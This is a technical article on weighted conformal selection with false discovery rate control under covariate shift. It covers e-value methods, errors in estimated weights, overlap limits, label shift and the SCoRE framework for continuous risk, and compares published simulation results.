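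More accurate knowledge of the outcome doesn't always make a better score. In the treatment simulations, Jin and Candès tried a score based on the true distribution of the outcome given the inputs, which a real user wouldn't know. They selected fewer good units with it than with an estimated version, because it rarely produced very small p-values. The user has to choose a score before making the selection. If they try several and keep the longest list, the false discovery rate guarantee no longer holds.

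### Avoiding random pruning

Lee and Ren try to recover the power of random pruning without the randomness, using *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expectation is at most 1 when the unit should not be selected, so a large e-value is evidence for selecting the unit. The e-BH procedure of Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas controls the FDR under any dependence among the e-values. It selects the k units with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(qk).

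Jin and Candès showed that WCS with deterministic pruning is a case of e-BH. Each unit that passes its cutoff gets the e-value m/(qR_j), and the others get zero. In the example, units 1 and 2 each have an e-value of 5, but a list of two requires each to have at least 7.5, so the list is empty.

Lee and Ren construct better e-values for outlier detection, which aims to find test units that don't come from the reweighted calibration distribution. For each unit, they find the most lenient score cutoff at which the estimated error rate is at most q. If the unit meets the cutoff, its e-value is the total weight divided by the combined weight of the unit and the calibration cases that also meet it. Otherwise its e-value is zero. They prove that this e-value is never smaller than the WCS e-value, so e-BH selects every unit that deterministic WCS selects, and sometimes more.

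The gap is usually very small, so Lee and Ren add a further step. They redraw the test unit from the pool many times, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and recompute the e-values. This shows how much of its permitted error the unit leaves unused, and they then raise the e-value to use up that amount. In simulations with 200 calibration cases and 200 test units, this increased power at every share of outliers, most of all when outliers were rare. They also tested the method on data about 10,391 students, some of whom had taken part in a programme to encourage a belief that intelligence can grow. Averaged over 100 random splits, it selected about as many students as WCS with heterogeneous pruning, and many more than deterministic WCS.

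The redrawing is random, but with enough draws the result hardly changes between runs. In the outlier simulations, Lee and Ren allowed one extra percentage point for simulation error, so the guaranteed limit was 11% instead of 10%. Their proof does not cover thresholds that vary from unit to unit. For a fixed threshold, they calibrate only on bad cases, as in a variant of WCS for outliers and unbalanced classes.

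### When to use WCS and when BH is enough

With plenty of calibration data, WCS and BH select nearly the same units. Jin and Candès prove that if the number of test units is fixed, the weights are bounded and there are no ties, the chance that the two lists are identical approaches 1 as the calibration data grow. In a bank marketing dataset with about 3,700 test units, the two methods disagreed on at most five. On the student data, with 256 test units, BH and both random versions of WCS chose the same students at every limit.

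BH is therefore adequate for most large screening problems with moderate weights, and it gives everyone the same list. The case for WCS is strongest with a few hundred calibration cases or very uneven weights, where large-sample theory gives little assurance and Lim's counterexample shows that BH's FDR can exceed its limit. WCS also suits a user who has promised a regulator or a client that the FDR will be at most 10%, and who knows the weights because the laboratory set the selection probabilities.

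Loss of power is a better reason to avoid WCS than computing time. In the three-unit example, BH always selects units 1 and 2, while WCS with homogeneous pruning selects nothing a third of the time. Computing time is seldom a problem, since an ordinary computer can handle the roughly 25 million auxiliary p-values needed for 5,000 test units. Of the two random pruning rules, homogeneous pruning stayed closer to BH in the simulations, and it is the only one for which Jin and Candès have proved that the difference from BH vanishes when the number of test units also grows. Its drawback is that an unlucky draw can remove the whole list, and a user who then switches to BH loses the exact guarantee.

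## Checking the weights, the overlap and the kind of shift

Most users of WCS have to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from test inputs, which doesn't require outcomes. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the test population, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

### How errors in the weights loosen the guarantee

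Write ŵ for the estimated weights. Jin and Candès measure their error by the worst ratio between true and estimated weights, in either direction:

$$\gamma=\sup_x\max\left\{\frac{\hat w(x)}{w(x)},\ \frac{w(x)}{\hat w(x)}\right\}.$$

If γ is 1.5, some input's weight is wrong by a factor of 1.5. They prove that if the user estimates the weights on separate data, WCS satisfies

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le q\cdot\mathbb E\left[\frac{\gamma^2}{1+q(\gamma^2-1)/m}\right]$$

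under all three pruning rules. The expectation averages over the data used to estimate the weights. With many test units the denominator is close to 1, so the bound is roughly qγ². For q = 0.1 and m = 100, it is about 0.12 when γ is 1.1, 0.22 when γ is 1.5, and 0.40 when γ is 2.

Only errors in the relative weights matter. In the example with ten calibration cases, rare inputs should have four times the weight of common ones. A user who believes that 25% of calibration inputs are rare, when the true figure is 20%, will give them only three times the weight. After the most favourable rescaling, γ² is 4/3, and with 100 test units the guaranteed limit is 13.3% instead of the nominal 10%.

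Users cannot compute γ, because it depends on the true weights at every possible input, including kinds of input that appear in none of their samples. If a classifier is accurate for 99% of inputs but wrong by a factor of ten for the rest, γ is 10. A user who assumes that γ is at most 1.2 can keep the FDR below 10% by running WCS at 6.9%, which is 10% divided by 1.44, but this guarantee depends on an assumption the user cannot verify. The bound is more useful as a warning about how fast errors can accumulate, and as a proof that the excess FDR disappears if the estimated weights become accurate everywhere.

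### Weights from propensity scores

In the treatment application, the calibration cases are people who received a treatment, and the test units are people who did not. The weight is proportional to (1 − e(x))/e(x), where the *propensity score* e(x) is the probability that a person with inputs x receives the treatment. Someone with a 20% chance of treatment gets a weight of 4. In practice e(x) is estimated, and errors in the estimate matter most for people who are rarely treated. Estimating 1% when the truth is 2% doubles the weight, while estimating 50% when the truth is 51% changes it by only 4%.

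The covariate shift assumption here becomes *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that among people with the same recorded inputs, receiving the treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. A randomised trial meets this condition by design, even if the chance of treatment depends on recorded features. Outside a trial it is an assumption that can fail, as in the college example. If unrecorded parental support makes students both more likely to join a school programme and more likely to do well in it, the p-values come out too small, and a better propensity model doesn't help. Jin and Candès leave selection under such confounding to future work.

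Jin and Candès simulated a mild shift. The chance of treatment ranged from 25% to 50%, so the weights differed by at most a factor of three. In the hardest setting, a tenth of the people did badly without treatment and slightly worse with it. Their poor results made them look like people who would benefit. The FDR still stayed within its 10% limit over 1,000 runs, as it did in the other settings. Power was highest when people who did badly without treatment tended to do well with it.

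The student data, known as NSLM, are partly synthetic and come from a real randomised experiment. Jin and Candès estimated propensity scores on 5,000 students, then used 997 treated students for calibration and 256 untreated ones as test units. The 997 came from a subset of 1,000, which is odd because only about a third of the students in the test subset were treated. Students at schools with moderate achievement showed the strongest evidence of a benefit. Jin and Candès give no error rate for these selections, so the example shows how to use estimated weights but doesn't test them.

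### Known and estimated weights compared

In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) did test them on anomaly (or outlier) detection, where the calibration data contain only normal cases. They combined eight datasets with three detectors and created the shifts themselves, so they knew the true weights. Each batch had 100 test cases, five of them anomalies, and the FDR limit was 10%. They fitted two kinds of classifier, each using 250 inputs from each population. Under the linear shift, the log-odds that a case came from the test population rose steadily with one summary of the inputs. Under the nonlinear shift, the log-odds depended on the product of two summaries. The table gives medians over the 24 combinations, with 1,000 calibration cases and the strongest shift of each type.

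| Method | FDR, linear shift | Power, linear shift | FDR, nonlinear shift | Power, nonlinear shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCS, known weights | 5.1% | 10.8% | 5.4% | 11.8% |
| WCS, logistic regression | 5.7% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| WCS, random forest | 6.8% | 11.7% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| BH, no weights | 24.8% | 30.8% | 11.7% | 12.8% |

Estimated weights did much better than no weights under the linear shift. But some failures don't show up in the medians. Under the nonlinear shift, the FDR was clearly above 10% in seven of the 24 combinations with logistic regression and in four with the random forest. This never happened with known weights.

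Logistic regression cannot represent the nonlinear shift, so going from 100 to 400 inputs per population left its error unchanged there, while cutting it by over 40% under the linear shift. The random forest did better under the nonlinear shift and worse under the linear one. A user without the true weights would not know which case applied. Hennhöfer and Preisach also point out that Jin and Candès's bound doesn't cover these fits, because the fits were not fully independent of the evaluation data.

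Capping large weights, a common precaution, did not reliably help. With logistic regression under the linear shift, a cap of three times the average weight raised the power from 11.0% to 20.4% but also raised the FDR from 5.7% to 10.0%. The extra selections occur because the capped weights represent a different population from the one the user is screening.

### Overlap and the smallest attainable p-value

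Even with perfect weights, WCS may find nothing. A test unit that scores below every calibration case still has a p-value of

$$p_{\min}=\frac{w(X)}{W+w(X)},$$

where W is again the total calibration weight.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases with an average weight of 1, 1,000 test units and an FDR limit of 10%. BH can select k units only if k p-values are at most 0.0001k. A unit with a weight of 1 has a minimum p-value of 1/1,001, so it can only appear on a list of at least 10 units. A unit with a weight of 10 has a minimum p-value of about 0.0099, so it can only appear on a list of at least 100, however high its predicted outcome. In WCS, the same minimum list sizes apply to R_j, the number that sets the unit's cutoff.

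This minimum p-value can make a valid procedure useless. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculated that with 1,000 unweighted calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, BH finds on average only 3.1% of the anomalies when there are five, but all of them when there are ten, even if the detector separates anomalies perfectly from normal cases in both settings. Under a shift, the units least like the calibration data have the highest minimum p-values, and these may be the units the user most wants to learn about.

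Each test unit's smallest possible p-value depends only on the weights, so a user can check these minimums before making any selections. BH can select k units only if the k-th smallest minimum is at most qk/m. If no k meets this condition, BH can't select anything, even with a better model, and the user needs more calibration data, a smaller batch (m) or a looser limit (q). Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee any discoveries.

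The *effective sample size*, a common summary of overlap, is the squared sum of the calibration weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the ten-case example it is 100/15.625 = 6.4, so the ten cases carry roughly as much information as 6.4 equally weighted ones. But this number can mislead when the weights are estimates. Under the nonlinear shift above, weights estimated by logistic regression typically gave an effective sample size about 20 times the true value. If some test inputs could never occur in the calibration data, no correct weight exists for them, but a classifier will usually still assign them weights.

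Even accurate overlap figures don't determine power, which also depends on whether the shifted input affects the score and on the number of calibration cases. Hennhöfer and Preisach ran simulations in which the calibration and test inputs shared half of their probability mass and the anomalies were always equally easy to detect. With 1,000 calibration cases and 50 anomalies among 1,000 test cases, WCS found 23.2% of the anomalies when the shifted input affected the score and 16.8% when it didn't, although the weights were identical. When the shifted input affected the score, calibrating on data from the test population itself found 55.9%. Raising the number of calibration cases to 5,000 in that design increased the figures to 45.4% for WCS and 61.0% for calibration on test-population data.

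The shift in the unrelated input did not require weights, because it left the scores of normal cases unchanged and BH was valid without them. In a similar simulation, unweighted BH found 57.0% of the anomalies. The first step of WCS found 32.4%, and homogeneous pruning reduced this to 16.5%. Pruning was still necessary, since the FDR before it was 11.5%. Most of the lost power therefore came from the correction, not the shift. This is a reason to leave out of the weights any input that is unrelated to both the score and the outcome, but wrongly leaving one out can invalidate the FDR guarantee.

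### When covariate shift holds only among bad cases

Suppose a laboratory discards the records of some inactive compounds as uninteresting, whatever their structure. In the remaining records, the share of compounds with any given structure that are active is too high, so the covariate shift assumption fails. But the inactive compounds still on record are a fair sample of those the laboratory tested.

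Jin and Candès's Algorithm 2 is a second version of WCS for such cases. It calibrates only on bad cases and needs the covariate shift to hold only among units that should not be selected, so the good units can have any distribution. If the score is minus the model's prediction, a test unit's p-value is the weighted share of bad calibration cases with a higher prediction, with the unit's own weight added. The separate cutoffs and the pruning work as before. The FDR is at most q times the share of test units that are bad.

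The second version needs one fixed threshold for all units, so it doesn't apply to the treatment problem. It also tends to have less power. With the clipped score, the original p-value equals the second version's p-value multiplied by the bad cases' share of the total weight. If that share is 60%, a p-value of 0.1 in the second version is 0.06 in the original. In the HIV data, where about 97% of the molecules are inactive, the difference would be small.

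Jin and Candès compared the two versions on a bank marketing dataset of 41,188 phone calls to potential clients, of which 4,640 were successful. They chose the test records with known probabilities that depended on age, marriage, education and housing. They then looked for successful calls at FDR limits of 20%, 50% and 80%, over 1,000 random splits. Both versions kept the FDR within the limit. The original version's FDR came close to the limit, and it found more successful calls than the second version did with the same classifier. A third approach, which trained the model only on unsuccessful calls, found far fewer. It therefore seems worth using known good cases to train the model, even when a user doesn't want to assume anything about the good cases.

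### When bad cases become more common

The original version gains its extra power by using the share of bad cases in the calibration data. If the test units have a different share, the same calculation can cause errors. In one of Choi's examples, 199 of 999 calibration cases are bad, so unweighted selection with the clipped score at a 10% limit is equivalent to calibrating on the bad cases alone at a 50% limit. This is appropriate if about 20% of the test units are bad, but not if 80% are.

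Write p for the share of bad cases in the calibration population and r for their share in the test population. Choi proves that if bad cases have the same score distribution in both, the worst possible FDR in large samples is

$$r\cdot\min\left\{1,\frac{q}{p}\right\}.$$

The FDR can exceed its limit only if bad cases are less common in the calibration population than in the test population. This can happen when a model is calibrated on an archive rich in past successes and then used to screen an ordinary compound library.

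Calibrating only on bad cases removes this risk, but if there are few of them, the p-values can't get very low. Choi considers adding a pilot, a random sample of the test population that the user labels before screening the rest. If 80 of 100 pilot cases are bad, the smallest possible p-value from the pilot alone is 1/81. Pooling them with the 199 older bad cases lowers it to 1/280. But pooling is safe only if the old and new bad cases have the same score distribution. When they differ, Choi's correction restores FDR control, but it never selects a unit that the pilot alone would have left out.

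A user can't tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift has occurred. During an outbreak, more patients have a fever, and a patient with a fever is also more likely than before to have the disease. Symptom data show only the first change. If the user has some outcomes from the new population, Jin and Candès suggest applying the second version of WCS to those labelled cases. It would treat the outcome as part of the data and flag cases whose outcomes don't fit the reweighted calibration data.

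### Continuous risks and deployed models

Conformal Alignment sorts a model's outputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Many errors vary in size, though. A predicted hospital stay, for example, can be wrong by one day or by ten. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, allow each case to have a risk L anywhere between 0 and 1. Their framework, SCoRE, can limit the average risk among the cases where the user relies on the model, which is the FDR if every risk is 0 or 1. It can instead limit the expected risk per test case, counting zero when the user doesn't rely on the model. This suits a user who has a fixed limit on total error.

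For the limit per test case, the rule is close to a weighted conformal p-value. Let s be a prediction of the risk, and α the limit. The user relies on the model for a new case, numbered n + 1, if

$$\frac{w_{n+1}+\sum_{i\le n}w_iL_i\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\le s_{n+1}\}}{\sum_{i\le n+1}w_i}\le\alpha.$$

Each calibration case that looked at least as safe as the new case counts in proportion to its weight and its actual risk. The new case's risk is unknown, so it counts as 1, the worst possible value. To limit the average risk among selected cases, SCoRE gives each case an e-value whose product with the unknown risk has an expected value of at most 1, then applies e-BH.

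Both limits hold exactly if the covariate shift assumption holds and the weights are known. Bai and Jin prove that, with weights estimated on separate data, both limits hold asymptotically if the average squared error of the weights goes to zero and some regularity conditions are met. The error condition is easier to meet than a small γ, because an error on very rare inputs barely affects the average. But their result gives no bound for a particular sample size.

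They can also protect against a wrong model of the weights. The user adjusts the weights until the calibration cases and the test cases have the same average predicted risk, counting only cases below the selection cutoff. In large samples, the limits then hold if either the weights or the risk predictions converge to the truth, a property called *double robustness*. If the risk predictions are right, matching them gives the right total risk even with wrong weights. Bai and Jin write that Jin and Candès's selection method has a similar property when its score approaches the true distribution of the outcome given the inputs. Double robustness still requires the covariate shift assumption. If the same inputs carry a different risk in the new population, a risk model that was right for the calibration data is wrong for the test units.

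In simulations, Bai and Jin estimated the weights under three unknown shifts, including one with interactions between inputs and one with several peaks. Both kinds of risk stayed within their limits. These results are more encouraging than Hennhöfer and Preisach's under a nonlinear shift, though the two teams used different tasks and shifts.

Of SCoRE's three applications, only drug discovery involved covariate shift. The risk was the difficulty of making a compound, counted only if the compound turned out to be inactive. Bai and Jin favoured test compounds whose molecular weight was far from 400, and estimated the covariate-shift weights with a classifier. The risks stayed within their limits, but the shift was mild. Among molecules with a molecular weight below 800, the true covariate-shift weights differ by less than a factor of 1.5. The other two applications, predicted stays in intensive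 care and AI-written radiology reports, each used random splits of a single dataset. They show that SCoRE can limit continuous risks for deployed models, but they don't test it on patients who differ from those in the calibration data.
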